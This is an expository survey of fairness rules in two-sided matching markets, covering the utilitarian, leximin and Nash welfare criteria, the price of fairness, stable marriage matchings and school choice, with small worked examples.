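# Fairness in two-sided matching markets: total utility against equity between groups

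## The problem: choosing one matching when several classes have a stake

A two-sided matching market pairs members of one group with members of another, such as workers with firms, students with schools, or drivers with passengers. With small changes, the same mathematics covers markets in which one side consists of things that have no preferences, such as flats or donated food. An algorithm usually does the pairing. If someone can score how good each possible result is, the algorithm can look for the one with the highest score. That result may still be bad for some people, such as an ethnic group, patients who are hard to match, or everyone on one side. Economists and computer scientists have proposed many rules for choosing a fairer result. These rules differ in how much total benefit they give up, and some leave people worse off without making anyone else better off.

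### The model

*Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* (Jain and Vaish, 2023) describes the market in a form that fits most cases. There are m workers and n firms, and each firm f has a capacity of c_f workers. A matching is a set of worker–firm pairs in which each worker appears at most once and each firm f at most c_f times. A worker's utility is the value they place on their assigned firm, and a firm's utility is the sum of the values it places on its assigned workers. Real markets add further limits. For assigning reviewers to conference papers, *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty* (2024) includes the number of reviews each paper needs, the load each reviewer can carry, and conflicts of interest. A matching that respects every limit is feasible. The empty matching, which pairs nobody, is also feasible unless a limit forbids it.

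Let u be a utility function that gives a number to every feasible matching M. The best matching, M*, is the one with the largest u(M). *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014) uses this set-up for organ swaps. In the simplest case, u(M) is total utility, the sum of everyone's utilities, and the rule that maximises it is the utilitarian rule.

The classes partition the agents, so each agent belongs to exactly one. A class can be any group whose treatment someone wants to compare, such as an ethnic group, a medical category, or one side of the market.

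### The rules, tried on two people and two posts

Person a belongs to class A and person b to class B. Two posts, x and y, have room for one person each. Person a values x at 10 and y at 6, and person b values x at 5 and y at 2. Being unplaced is worth 0, and the posts have no preferences.

Seven matchings are feasible, with utilities (a's first) of (10, 2), (6, 5), (10, 0), (6, 0), (0, 5), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Both people prefer x. Giving it to b instead of a changes the utilities from (10, 2) to (6, 5), so a loses 4 and b gains 3.

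Under the utilitarian rule, a gets x because 10 + 2 = 12 is greater than 6 + 5 = 11. Maximin ranks matchings only by the utility of the worst-off party, which is 2 if a gets x and 5 if b does, so b gets x. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the utility of the second worst-off party, then the third, and so on. Nash welfare is the product of the utilities, which is 20 if a gets x and 30 if b does, so b gets x under this rule too. Some authors use the geometric mean instead, which ranks matchings identically.

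These rules belong to one family, alpha fairness, which *Operational Research* (2023) describes. A parameter α sets the importance of fairness. An α of 0 gives the utilitarian rule, 1 gives Nash welfare, and maximin is the limit as α grows without bound. For values other than 1, the rule maximises the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α) over individuals. In the example, the choice switches from (10, 2) to (6, 5) at an α of about 0.34, well below the value that gives Nash welfare.

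A blunter method is to weight the classes, multiplying one class's utilities by a factor w before adding up. With the weight on class B, the candidate matchings (10, 2) and (6, 5) score 10 + 2w and 6 + 5w, so the second wins once w exceeds 4/3. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, also start from an allocation and work out which weights would make it optimal, which is useful when a policy's makers never mentioned weights. For example, someone who picks (6, 5) over (10, 2) is in effect counting a unit of utility for class B as worth at least a third more than a unit for class A.

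One approach is to guarantee one class a minimum utility and choose the matching with the highest total among those that meet it. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) sets this minimum as a share of the most that the class could get in any matching. Person b can get at most 5, so a minimum of 40% (a utility of 2) changes nothing and any higher minimum gives b post x. *Group Fair Matchings using Convex Cost Functions* (2025) instead sets a minimum for total utility and looks for the fairest matching that meets it.

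The last criterion is parity, which requires classes to receive equal utility or equal match rates. Requiring equal match rates does not lower total utility here, since (10, 2) already places everyone, but requiring equal utility rules out every matching except the empty one.

An organiser can soften some of these choices by drawing the matching at random and comparing expected utilities. Suppose (10, 2) has probability p and (6, 5) has probability 1 − p. Then a expects 6 + 4p and b expects 5 − 3p. The utilitarian rule still sets p = 1 and leximin still sets p = 0. The Nash product is now 30 + 2p − 12p², which peaks at p = 1/12, so Nash welfare mixes the two. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) gives small examples in which the Nash lottery also lies between the utilitarian and leximin choices. Randomising also makes equal expected utilities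 possible at (5, 5), if b always gets x and a gets y with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise.

| Rule | Choice without lotteries | Total utility lost | Choice with lotteries | Total utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (10, 2) | 0 | (10, 2) | 0 |
| Leximin | (6, 5) | 8.3% | (6, 5) | 8.3% |
| Nash welfare | (6, 5) | 8.3% | (6.33, 4.75) | 7.6% |
| Class B's utilities count double | (6, 5) | 8.3% | (6, 5) | 8.3% |
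| Floor of 3 for class B | (6, 5) | 8.3% | (8.67, 3) | 2.8% |
| Equal match rates, then highest total | (10, 2) | 0 | (10, 2) | 0 |
| Equal utility, then highest total | (0, 0) | 100% | (5, 5) | 16.7% |

### The price of fairness

The losses in the table are instances of a standard measure. If M* maximises u and M_f is the matching that a fair rule chooses, then

price of fairness = (u(M*) − u(M_f)) / u(M*).

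For leximin that is (12 − 11)/12, or 1/12. Dickerson and colleagues take the definition from Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, and it has become the usual one for matching. The price of fairness measures only the net loss, which here is 1 because person a loses 4 and b gains 3. It also uses the utilitarian rule as its baseline, so that rule's price is zero by definition. Anyone who thinks b's gains deserve extra weight need not regard the 1/12 reduction in total utility as a loss.

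Papers define the price of fairness differently. *Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023) defines it as the maximum welfare divided by the maximum welfare of any fair allocation. That would be 12/11 for leximin here, and infinite for the empty matching. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) takes the largest price over all possible instances, so its figure describes the worst case and is little guide to a given market. The same paper introduces a "strong" price, which uses the worst fair allocation instead of the best. The two prices differ for maximin with lotteries, where (6, 5) and (5, 5) both qualify because each has a minimum of 5. As a share of total utility, the ordinary price is 1/12 and the strong price is 1/6.

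All of this assumes that a's 10 and b's 5 are in the same units. If b had reported on a scale twice as large, the two candidates would be (10, 4) and (6, 10), and the utilitarian rule would change its choice. On a scale ten times the original, they would be (10, 20) and (6, 50), and maximin would also change its choice, because a would become the worst-off party. The Nash choice stays the same in both cases. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) proves that this holds in general, because multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant multiplies every matching's product by the same constant and so preserves the ranking.

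Nash welfare has its own sensitivity, to the baseline from which gains are measured. The calculation above measures gains relative to being unplaced. Aldridge measures them relative to the average a person would get under uniform random assignment, which in the example is 8 for a and 3.5 for b. No matching or lottery gives both people more than those averages, so the product is never positive and the rule gives no guidance.

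### When a rule leaves something on the table

A matching is Pareto-efficient if no other feasible matching makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In the example, only (10, 2) and (6, 5) qualify. Pareto efficiency is therefore a much weaker requirement than highest total utility, and it cannot settle the dispute over post x. It does rule out the other five matchings, because in each case (10, 2) or (6, 5) makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

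Most of the rules avoid those five automatically. Suppose a rule chooses the matching that maximises some function W of individual utilities, and W rises whenever one person's utility rises and nobody's falls. If another matching made someone better off and nobody worse off, it would have a higher W, so the rule would not have chosen the first. This holds for the sum, any weighted sum with positive weights, and, if all utilities are positive, every member of the alpha family with finite α. Maximising the total subject to a floor also avoids those five, because any such improvement on the chosen matching would still meet the floor and have a higher total.

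*School Choice as a One-Sided Matching Problem* (2013) proves the result for sums of transformed utilities and adds that the converse fails, because some efficient matchings do not maximise the sum under any increasing transformation applied to everyone. For example, one matching may be worth (1, 3) to a and b, and the only alternative (4, 2). Both are efficient, since a prefers the second and b prefers the first. But the second has the higher minimum and the higher maximum, so its sum is larger under every such transformation.

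A matching that maximizes Nash welfare may be inefficient when every matching leaves someone with zero utility. Aldridge's proof of efficiency relies on the fact that an improvement would make one factor in the product larger and none smaller, but this raises the product only if no other factor is zero. If post y is removed from the example, someone always gets nothing, so every product is 0 and the empty matching ties with giving x to a. Jain and Vaish set such cases aside, while other authors first maximize the number of people with positive utility.

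Maximin fails the test more seriously, because the minimum does not rise when only the better-off person gains. Among lotteries, (5, 5) and (6, 5) tie at 5, so a maximin organiser could choose (5, 5) and leave *a* unplaced one time in six for no one's benefit. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the utility of the second worst-off party, so it chooses (6, 5). It never chooses wastefully, because a gain for someone at nobody's expense raises at least one entry in the sorted list of utilities and lowers none, and leximin prefers the higher list. *The Price of Opportunity Fairness in Matroid Allocation Problems* (2024) describes the same tie-break for maximin between groups.

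The parity requirement itself causes waste, which no tie-break can remove. The matching (6, 5) is better for a than (5, 5) and no worse for b, but equal utility forbids it because only a gains. Without lotteries, the requirement forbids every placement. Other measures of equality also fail to rule out waste. Chang and colleagues point out that a lottery in which nobody is ever matched has a Gini coefficient of 0, the score for perfect equality. *Fair-by-design matching* (2018) considers a rule that holds the best-off down as far as possible, and has to add Pareto efficiency as a separate condition because a procedure that always returned the empty matching would otherwise pass.

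Allowing a gap between classes helps only if the gap is large enough. If the permitted gap is 1, then (6, 5) is available. If it is 0.9 and lotteries are not allowed, the organiser must return to (0, 0), which leaves both people worse off. Hu and Chen prove a similar result for classification, where a program decides who receives a favourable decision. They study the support vector machine, a standard method, with a limit on how differently it may treat two groups. From any optimal solution under a nonzero limit, some tightening of the limit leaves at least one group worse off and neither better off. For some starting points, a tightening harms both groups. They also demonstrate the effect on a real dataset. The theorem concerns classifiers, and it shows that some tightenings are harmful, not that all are. Whether such losses can be justified is a moral question, which philosophers discuss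 under the name "levelling down".

A score that does not increase with everyone's utility can rank a worse matching above a better one. McElfresh and Dickerson examine a rule that favours one class when the gap between classes is at or below a threshold and uses the total when the gap is larger. In its strict form, a matching within the threshold scores zero unless the favoured class gets its maximum. If B is the favoured class and the threshold is 8, (10, 2) scores 0, while (10, 0), which is worse for B and no better for A, scores 10. In the example, (6, 5) still scores highest. But McElfresh and Dickerson note that the rule's choices are not always Pareto-efficient, and they drop the strict form as too harsh.

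### Persons and classes

So far each class has had one member. When a class has several, its total can rise even though one of them loses. Suppose a and b are in the same class and a second class is unaffected by who gets x. Going from (6, 5) to (10, 2) raises the first class's total from 11 to 12, so one class gains and no class loses, but b drops from 5 to 2.

Efficiency among class totals is more demanding than efficiency among individuals. If a change helps one person and hurts nobody, it raises some class total and lowers none, so a matching that allows no improvement in class totals allows no individual improvement either. The reverse does not hold, as (6, 5) shows. Aleksandrov and Walsh (2020), in *Group Envy Freeness and Group Pareto Efficiency in Fair Division*, prove a parallel result for a condition that covers every possible group of a given size at once. With groups of one, their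 condition is ordinary Pareto efficiency. With a single group of everybody, it is the utilitarian rule, and the sizes between give conditions of intermediate strength. Their example has two agents and two items, which the first agent values at 1 and 2 and the second at 2 and 1. Giving both items to the first agent is efficient among individuals but not for the pair, because giving each agent their favourite raises the pair's average from 1.5 to 2 while lowering the first agent's utility from 3 to 2.

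Much of the work on classes values a class by the total utility of its members. Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items*, define the value of a bundle to a class as the highest total utility its members could get from it with one item each. A rule that maximises Nash welfare over those values is even-handed between classes but purely utilitarian within each one. They show that when such a rule allocates all the items, the result is efficient in terms of class values. They also define a weaker condition, that no item is wasted. An item is wasted if some class would gain from it but it is either unallocated or adds nothing to the class that holds it. Avoiding waste does not guarantee efficiency. In their example, an allocation with class values of 2 and 3 wastes nothing, although 3 and 3 is feasible.

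Comparing classes of different sizes also requires choosing between total utility and utility per head. A class of three with a total of 12 is better off than a class of one with 5 by total, but worse off per head, 4 against 5. *Expected Maximin Fairness in Max-Cut and other Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2024) identifies the worst-off group by utility per head. This choice can change which matching is selected under maximin, but not under Nash welfare with fixed class sizes, because dividing by size only rescales the product.

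### Whose utility counts

Suppose the posts in the example, which had no preferences, now each have an employer with its own utility. The employer at x gets 1 from hiring a and 4 from hiring b; the employer at y gets 3 from a and 2 from b. Counting both workers and employers, matching a to x and b to y gives a total utility of 15, and swapping them gives 18. The matching that looked like a concession to b now has the highest total. Jain and Vaish give a more extreme example with two workers and two firms, where the matching that maximises Nash welfare for one side leaves every worker with nothing. *Fair Stable Matching* (2026) also multiplies the utilities of both sides, in marriage markets. The resulting matching need not be stable, meaning that two people might both prefer each other to their partners.

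Sometimes the algorithm maximises the utility of a party that belongs to neither side. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes a common approach to automated decisions in which the decision-maker pursues its own benefit, subject to a fairness constraint towards the people it decides about. A platform that takes a commission on each match is one such decision-maker. Suppose the operator of the two posts earns 3 for placing a in x and 1 for any other placement. It earns 4 from its best matching and 2 from the one that gives x to b. Switching to the second matching reduces the two workers' total utility by a twelfth and the operator's income by half.

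## Marriage markets: fairness between the two sides

A marriage market is a two-sided market in which both sides have preferences and each person gets at most one partner. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1962. The literature calls the two sides men and women, but the results also apply to tutors and pupils, or to lodgers and resident landlords. The classes being compared here are the two sides. A matching can give one side its favourites and leave the other with what remains, and the standard procedure tends to do this.

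### Stability and deferred acceptance

A blocking pair is a man and a woman who are not matched to each other but would both prefer to be. A matching with no blocking pair is stable. Organisers value stability because a blocking pair has a reason to ignore the organiser and pair up privately.

*Fair Stable Matching* includes a market with five men and five women, whose preferences run from best to worst:

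| Man | Preferences | Woman | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w4, w3, w2, w1, w5 | w1 | m2, m1, m3, m4, m5 |
| m2 | w5, w4, w2, w3, w1 | w2 | m5, m1, m2, m3, m4 |
| m3 | w5, w1, w3, w4, w2 | w3 | m3, m1, m5, m4, m2 |
| m4 | w5, w2, w1, w4, w3 | w4 | m5, m4, m1, m2, m3 |
| m5 | w3, w2, w4, w5, w1 | w5 | m4, m1, m3, m2, m5 |

Gale and Shapley's procedure, deferred acceptance, finds a stable matching for any such lists. Suppose the men propose. In the first round each man proposes to his first choice, so m1 proposes to w4, m5 to w3, and m2, m3 and m4 all to w5. Of her three proposals, w5 holds the one she likes best, from m4, and rejects the other two. In the second round m2 proposes to w4, who rejects him because she prefers m1, and m3 proposes to w1, who has no other proposal. In the third round m2 proposes to w2, who also has no other proposal. Every man's proposal is now held, so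 the matching is final: m1–w4, m2–w2, m3–w1, m4–w5 and m5–w3.

If the women propose instead, w2 and w4 both propose first to m5, who keeps w2. Then w4 proposes to m4, who rejects her because he already holds a proposal from his first choice, and then to m1, who accepts. The result is m1–w4, m2–w1, m3–w3, m4–w5 and m5–w2. The couples m1–w4 and m4–w5 are the same as before. w1, w2 and w3 each get their first choice instead of their third, while m2 drops from his third choice to his last, m3 from his second to his third and m5 from his first to his second.

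In general, the proposing side gets its best stable partners and the other side gets its worst. To see why, suppose that men propose and that some man is rejected by a woman he could have had in a stable matching. Let the first such rejection be the one in which w rejects m in favour of m′, and let S be a stable matching that pairs m with w. No woman m′ could have had in a stable matching has rejected him yet, so he prefers w to his partner in S. She also prefers him to m, her partner in S. They therefore block S, so S cannot be stable, which is a contradiction. So every man ends up with the best partner he has in any stable matching.

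The women's half follows. Suppose the procedure gives w to m, but some stable matching gives her a man she likes less. In that matching m has someone other than w, and he likes w better because she is his best stable partner. So m and w again form a blocking pair.

### Compromises among the stable matchings

The number of stable matchings between these extremes can grow exponentially with the size of the market. In *A new approach to bipartite stable matching optimization*, Fleiner, Frank and Király (2024) describe how these matchings are related. If every woman keeps the better of her partners from any two stable matchings, the result is also stable, and every man gets the worse of his two partners. The two sides' interests are therefore opposed throughout the set of stable matchings, so a compromise has to choose a matching between the extremes.

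Any stable matching is Pareto-efficient when nobody is indifferent between partners. Suppose a change made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person would have a new partner whom they prefer. The new partner would also have changed partners and, being neither worse off nor indifferent, would be better off too. The two would then have been a blocking pair in the original matching, which stability rules out. This argument counts the utility of both sides, so it fails when only one side's utility counts, as in school choice.

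Three older criteria for choosing among stable matchings use ranks, where a first choice has rank 0, a second choice rank 1, and so on. The egalitarian stable matching has the lowest sum of ranks over everybody. The minimum-regret stable matching minimizes the worst rank that anyone receives. The sex-equal stable matching has the smallest difference between the men's sum of ranks and the women's.

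The name "egalitarian stable matching" is misleading. Jain, Jha and Solanki (2025) point out in *Fairness and Efficiency in Two-Sided Matching Markets* that "egalitarian welfare" elsewhere means the utility of the least happy agent, which maximin maximizes. If utility falls by one with each rank, the egalitarian stable matching is the utilitarian choice among stable matchings. The minimum-regret stable matching is the maximin choice.

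The market above has exactly two stable matchings. If a first choice is worth 5 and a last choice 1, they compare as follows:

| | Men propose | Women propose |
|---|---|---|
| Men's total utility | 22 | 18 |
| Women's total utility | 17 | 23 |
| Total utility | 39 | 41 |
| Sum of ranks | 11 | 9 |
| Worst rank | 2 | 4 |
| Gap between the sides | 5 | 5 |
| Product of all ten utilities | 607,500 | 562,500 |

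The egalitarian criterion selects the women's matching, and minimum regret selects the men's. The two matchings tie on the sex-equal criterion. The women's matching has a total of 41, the highest of any complete matching here, stable or not. Requiring stability therefore does not lower the total, but choosing minimum regret lowers it by 2, or 4.9%.

The choice also depends on whether fairness is measured between individuals or between the two sides. Maximin applied to the ten individuals selects the men's matching, because the women's matching gives m2 his last choice. Applied to the side totals, maximin selects the women's matching, where the worse-off side has a total of 18 rather than 17. Nash welfare also favours the men's matching when calculated from individual utilities and the women's matching when calculated from side totals, whose product is 414 for the women's matching and 374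 for the men's.

The criteria also differ in how hard they are to compute. *Fair Stable Matching* reviews the results for n men and n women. In 1987, Dan Gusfield published an algorithm for minimum regret that takes a number of steps proportional to n², and Robert Irving, Paul Leather and Gusfield published one for the egalitarian criterion that takes a number proportional to n⁴. Akiko Kato proved in 1993 that finding a sex-equal stable matching is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n.

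The egalitarian algorithm uses rotations. A rotation is a ring of couples in which each man moves to the next man's partner, making the men in the ring worse off and the women better off. The example has one rotation: m2 moves to w1, m3 to w3 and m5 to w2. The men lose 4 units of utility and the women gain 6, so its weight is +2. In a larger market, some rotations become possible only after others. The algorithm starts from the men's best matching and finds the set of rotations with the highest total weight that respects this order. Finding this set is a standard network flow problem.

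The method only adds up weights, so it also works for other objectives that are sums over couples. Fleiner and colleagues note that each couple can be assigned any value. An organiser can therefore give women's utility, say, half the weight of men's and still compute the best stable matching quickly. In the example, the men's matching is best for any weight on women below 2/3. The sex-equal criterion is the absolute difference of two sums, so it cannot be expressed as a sum of rotation weights.

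Leximin is harder to compute than minimum regret once institutions take several people and utilities are arbitrary numbers. In *On Achieving Fairness and Stability in Many-to-One Matchings*, Narang, Biswas and Narahari (2020) look for the stable matching that is leximin-best over students and colleges together. They are motivated by admission to Indian engineering colleges, where nearly all students rank the colleges alike and an exam ranks the students. If everyone on each side shares one strict ranking, a stable matching gives the top college the top block of students, the second college the next block, and so on. The algorithm only has to choose the block sizes, and it runs in polynomial time. Without shared rankings, the problem is NP-hard, even if nobody is indifferent.

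That freedom over block sizes comes from a weaker definition of stability. For Narang and colleagues, a student and a college block a matching only if the college would replace a student it already has. They do not block it if the student simply wants an empty place at a better college. Under the usual definition, the top college would fill up first, and the newer colleges that Narang and colleagues want to help would get only the students left over.

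### The Nash-welfare stable matching

*Fair Stable Matching* proposes a fourth criterion, which is to choose the stable matching with the highest product of everyone's utilities, known as Nash welfare. A first choice is worth n and a last choice 1, so no factor is zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the rotation method then works with new weights. In the example, the rotation divides the men's product by 5 and multiplies the women's by 125/27, or about 4.6. The overall product falls by 7%, so the algorithm leaves the rotation out and returns the men's matching. The paper proves that the method always finds the stable matching with the highest Nash welfare, in at most on the order of n⁴ log n steps.

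A second example from the same paper shows the intended compromise. One stable matching has a rank sum of 15 and a gap of 7 between the sides. Another has a gap of 2 but a rank sum of 16. The Nash choice has a rank sum of 15 and a gap of 3, so here it is a good tie-break that narrows the first matching's gap without losing any total utility.

As with the two posts, the Nash choice depends on the baseline from which utility is measured. If everyone's utility in the first example were one unit higher, so that a first choice was worth 6 and a last choice 2, the women's matching would have the higher product. The egalitarian and minimum-regret choices would stay the same.

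The experiments used 100,000 random markets per setting, with 25 men and 25 women in the main comparison. Preferences were either uniformly random or tilted towards popular people in one of three ways. The paper averaged the rank sum, worst rank, gap between sides and Nash welfare for each of the four criteria. No rival beat the Nash matching on any two of these averages at once. On a circular plot of all four measures, where a smaller area is better, the Nash matching's area was at least 93.5% smaller than any rival's.

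That percentage is a poor guide to how much better off people were. The plot rescales each measure so that the best of the four methods scores 0 and the worst scores 1, however close together they are. Computing an area also multiplies scores, which exaggerates differences. The averages don't describe a single market well either. With 25 on each side, the standard deviation of the gap between the sides was about half its mean under the Nash rule. The paper gives no worst-case guarantee for the Nash matching on the other three measures.

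### Fairness on both sides without stability

Every criterion so far requires the matching to be stable, and some markets have only one stable matching to choose. Other work starts from fairness and drops the stability requirement.

In *Two-Sided Matching Meets Fair Division*, Freeman, Micha and Shah study markets in which both sides have several partners, such as students who take several courses. Their fairness condition, double envy-freeness up to one match, requires each student to value their own courses at least as much as any other student's courses with one course removed. Each teacher must likewise value the students in their own course at least as much as those in any other course with one student removed. The condition always holds in a marriage market, because each person has at most one partner, and removing that partner leaves nothing to envy.

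Suppose five students each take two of five courses, and each course has two places. All students rank the courses from 1 to 5, and all teachers rank the students from 1 to 5. In a round robin, students take turns choosing the best course that still has a place. This is always fair to the students up to one match, because if you ignore the first course another student chose, each of their remaining choices came after one of yours.

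Letting students choose courses in turn may be unfair to the teachers. If the students choose in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then course 1 may get students 1 and 2, and course 2 may get students 3 and 4. The teacher of course 2 may value student 2 alone more than students 3 and 4 together, and would then prefer course 1's group even with student 1 removed.

Freeman and colleagues solve this by changing the order. They place each successive student two positions further along, wrapping round at the end, where two is the number of courses per student. The order becomes 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, and after two rounds the result is:

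| Number | Courses for the student with this number | Students for the course with this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 5 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 5 |

The two columns contain the same five pairs of numbers in a different order. Both sides rank those numbers the same way, so the guarantee for students also holds for teachers.

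This matching is not stable because student 1 would rather have course 2 than course 3, and the teacher of course 2 would rather have student 1 than student 5. When participants share rankings, a stable matching tends to pair the best with the best, while double envy-freeness spreads them out.

The algorithm requires everyone on a side to have the same ranking, although the values behind the ranking may differ. The two sides must also have the same total number of places, so that a complete matching can fill them all. If one side has fewer agents, the algorithm adds dummy agents to it and removes them at the end. If only one side shares a ranking, a fair complete matching still exists when the sides are of equal size and everybody has two partners. Freeman and colleagues construct markets just outside this case that have no such matching, with two partners per agent on one side and three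 or more on the other. This impossibility result applies to a strict version of the fairness condition, which must hold for every set of values consistent with the rankings.

Completeness also rules out the empty matching, which envy-freeness alone would permit.

### Different demands from each side

Jain and colleagues raise a similar objection to envy-freeness for the course side, because if every course gets poor teaching assistants, no instructor envies another even though all of them are badly off. In their model, which comes from assigning assistants in a university department, every course must get the number of assistants it needs, with an average value to the instructor of at least k. For assistants, the condition is that none may prefer another's course while having an equal or higher grade in it, which resembles the ban on justified envy in school choice.

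Such a matching may not exist. If two people with equal grades want the same post, the one who doesn't get it has a valid complaint. Deciding whether such a matching exists is NP-complete even when there are two courses, the two instructors agree on each assistant's value, and the assistants all have the same grades and like both courses equally. Nobody can envy anybody in that case, so the difficulty comes from the requirement on each course's average value. Suppose each course needs half the assistants, and k equals the average value of all the assistants. Both courses reach k only if the assistants can be divided into two groups of equal size and equal total value. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is a well-known hard problem.

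The problem stays NP-complete even when every course needs one assistant, no course has more than three candidates and no candidate wants more than three courses. It is also NP-complete when every course needs two assistants and instructors use only the values 0 to 3. The hard cases depend on assistants being indifferent between courses. Jain and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for when each course needs one assistant and there are no such ties. They also give polynomial-time algorithms for a single course, for assistants who each want only one course, and for courses with at most one more candidate than they need. A department can therefore make its problem easier by having applicants rank their courses strictly, at least when each course needs one assistant.

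### How much stability fairness costs

Qin (2026), in *Fairness-Stability Trade-offs in Many-to-One Matching*, measures how far fairness moves a market from stability. Firms hire workers, and the organiser can set wages. The fairness condition, envy-freeness up to one worker, applies only between firms. Each firm must value its own workers at least as much as any other firm's workers with one removed. Workers care about pay but not about which firm employs them.

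Stability is also defined differently here. A group of firms and workers may break away if it could produce more on its own than its members now receive in profits and wages. The stability of a matching, α, is the largest fraction for which some set of wages gives every possible group at least α times what it could produce on its own. When α = 1, no group can gain by leaving, which requires every worker to be at a firm that values them most.

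δ describes how much firms disagree about workers. It is the smallest ratio, across all workers, of a worker's value at a firm that has a use for them to their value at their best firm. If δ is 1, all firms interested in a worker value that worker equally, so moving the worker between them loses no value. If δ is 0.1, some worker is worth ten times as much at their best firm as at another firm that would still like to have them.

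Qin proves that with two firms, a fair matching with α of at least (1+δ)/2 always exists and that no higher guarantee is possible. The bound is reached with two identical workers, worth 1 each to firm 1 and δ each to firm 2. Output is highest, at 2, if firm 1 hires both. But firm 2 would then have no workers and would still envy firm 1 after one of firm 1's workers was removed. Fairness therefore requires each firm to hire one worker, which gives an output of 1+δ.

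When δ is 0.5, output falls from 2 to 1.5. If each worker earns 0.5, firm 1 makes a profit of 0.5 and firm 2 makes none. Firm 1 and the two workers together receive 1.5 but could produce 2 without firm 2, so they get 75% of what they could get by leaving, which equals (1+0.5)/2.

Qin also shows that with two firms, α always equals a matching's output as a share of the maximum. The lost stability therefore equals the price of fairness, which is (1−δ)/2 in the worst case. The guarantee comes from a simple procedure that, in each round, matches the most valuable remaining pair of a firm and a worker, then the most valuable remaining pair for the other firm. The first worker in a round goes to their best firm, and the second keeps at least a share δ of their best value.

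With three firms, the losses in output and stability can differ, because a wage cut that helps one employer may lead two rivals to make offers. In one of Qin's examples, a matching keeps 87.8% of maximum output but only 86.3% stability. The guarantee for three firms is (1+2δ)/3 when δ is at most a half. For larger δ, Qin's upper and lower bounds are within 0.012 of each other. For four or more firms, only upper and lower bounds are known, and both approach δ as the number of firms grows. Large markets with strong disagreement about workers can therefore lose almost all their stability under this form of fairness.

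### Editing the scores after training

Many platforms use a trained model to score the people they match. If a regulator asks a platform to reduce the influence of race or gender on these scores, retraining the model may be expensive. Singh and Prasad (2026), in *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?*, study a cheaper alternative. The classes they consider are groups of applicants on one side of the market.

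The model represents each applicant as a list of numbers and computes scores from it. The edit standardises the data, finds the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and removes a chosen fraction γ of each applicant's component in that direction. The platform then recomputes the scores with the unchanged model and runs deferred acceptance again, rather than adjusting a finished matching.

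Small edits can have large effects because raising one applicant's score may displace another, who then displaces a third. The removed direction may also carry information about merit. In simulations, the overlap between this direction and merit had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss in total utility. Random changes to the scores reduced total utility only about a fifth as much as an edit of the same size along the group direction. Even after the edit, simple classifiers could identify an applicant's group almost perfectly from the data.

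Singh and Prasad prove limits on how much an edit can change average utility in markets where everyone on each side shares one ranking, both before and after the edit. In these markets the best applicant gets the best place, the second-best gets the second-best, and so on, so an edit that gives one applicant a better place must give another a worse one. The worst-case limit was useless in practice, averaging about 260,000 in markets where the real change averaged less than 0.1. A version that allows a 5% chance of failure gave a meaningful limit in 69% to 87% of cases.

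Before deployment, a screening test measures how often places disagree about which of two applicants is better. If they disagree on more than 55% of pairs at any tested strength, the market is out of scope. The test rejects the edit unless some strength of it closes at least 40% of the gap between the groups' average place quality while keeping at least 90% of the matching's advantage over random assignment.

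The test gave the correct verdict on all 30 new simulated markets, ten built for each of the three verdicts. It passed none of the 20 markets that should not have passed, but the true false-pass rate could still be as high as 16%. The verdict also depended on market size. When group and merit overlapped, the test rejected every market with 200 applicants but judged 22 of the 30 markets with 400 applicants to be out of scope.

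Results were less encouraging in markets built from real records of American law school applicants, Brazilian national exam candidates and participants in a speed-dating experiment, with 30 runs for each of three scoring models. None met the exact conditions of the theorems. Under a simple matrix factorisation, the edit passed in every speed-dating run, 70% of the Brazilian runs and no law school runs. Under both neural network models, every run was out of scope. The test is therefore least able to approve edits for the kinds of model that need the most computation to retrain.

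The edit is not clearly the best one available either. In simulated markets where the group difference was mostly spurious, it closed 61% of the gap and raised total utility by 2.4%. Simply rescaling each group's scores to the same average and spread closed 97% of the gap and raised total utility by 1.2%. Total utility could rise because the original scores were biased, so the original matching did not maximize it.

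## School choice: priorities against Pareto efficiency

In many cities, families can apply to any public school, and a central algorithm assigns the places. Each student ranks the schools. Each school has a fixed number of places and a priority order over students, which the district draws up from rules about siblings, distance from home or exam results. The algorithms used for marriage markets can treat this order as the school's preference list, but it represents students' claims to a place rather than what the school prefers. Only students' utility therefore counts towards Pareto efficiency, and a stable matching is no longer always efficient.

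### Justified envy

A student has justified envy if they prefer another school to their own and that school has admitted someone with lower priority. Economists who study school choice often call a matching without justified envy "fair". A fair matching is also stable if no student gets a school they find unacceptable and no school has an empty place that a student would prefer to their own.

Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, show the conflict with efficiency in an example with three students and three schools, each with one place:

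| Student | Preferences | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C | B | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C | 1, 2, 3 |

Suppose the students propose in deferred acceptance. Student 1 applies to B, and students 2 and 3 apply to A, which holds 3 and rejects 2. Student 2 then applies to B and displaces 1. Student 1 applies to A and displaces 3. Student 3 applies to B, is rejected, and ends up at C. The result is 1–A, 2–B, 3–C.

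If students 1 and 2 swapped places, both would get their first choice. But student 3 prefers A to C and has higher priority at A than student 2, so the swap would give student 3 justified envy. Student 3's priority therefore blocks the swap, even though student 3 would be at C either way. If first, second and third choices are worth 3, 2 and 1, the swap would raise total utility from 5 to 7, the most that any matching achieves. The price of fairness is 2/7, or about 29%.

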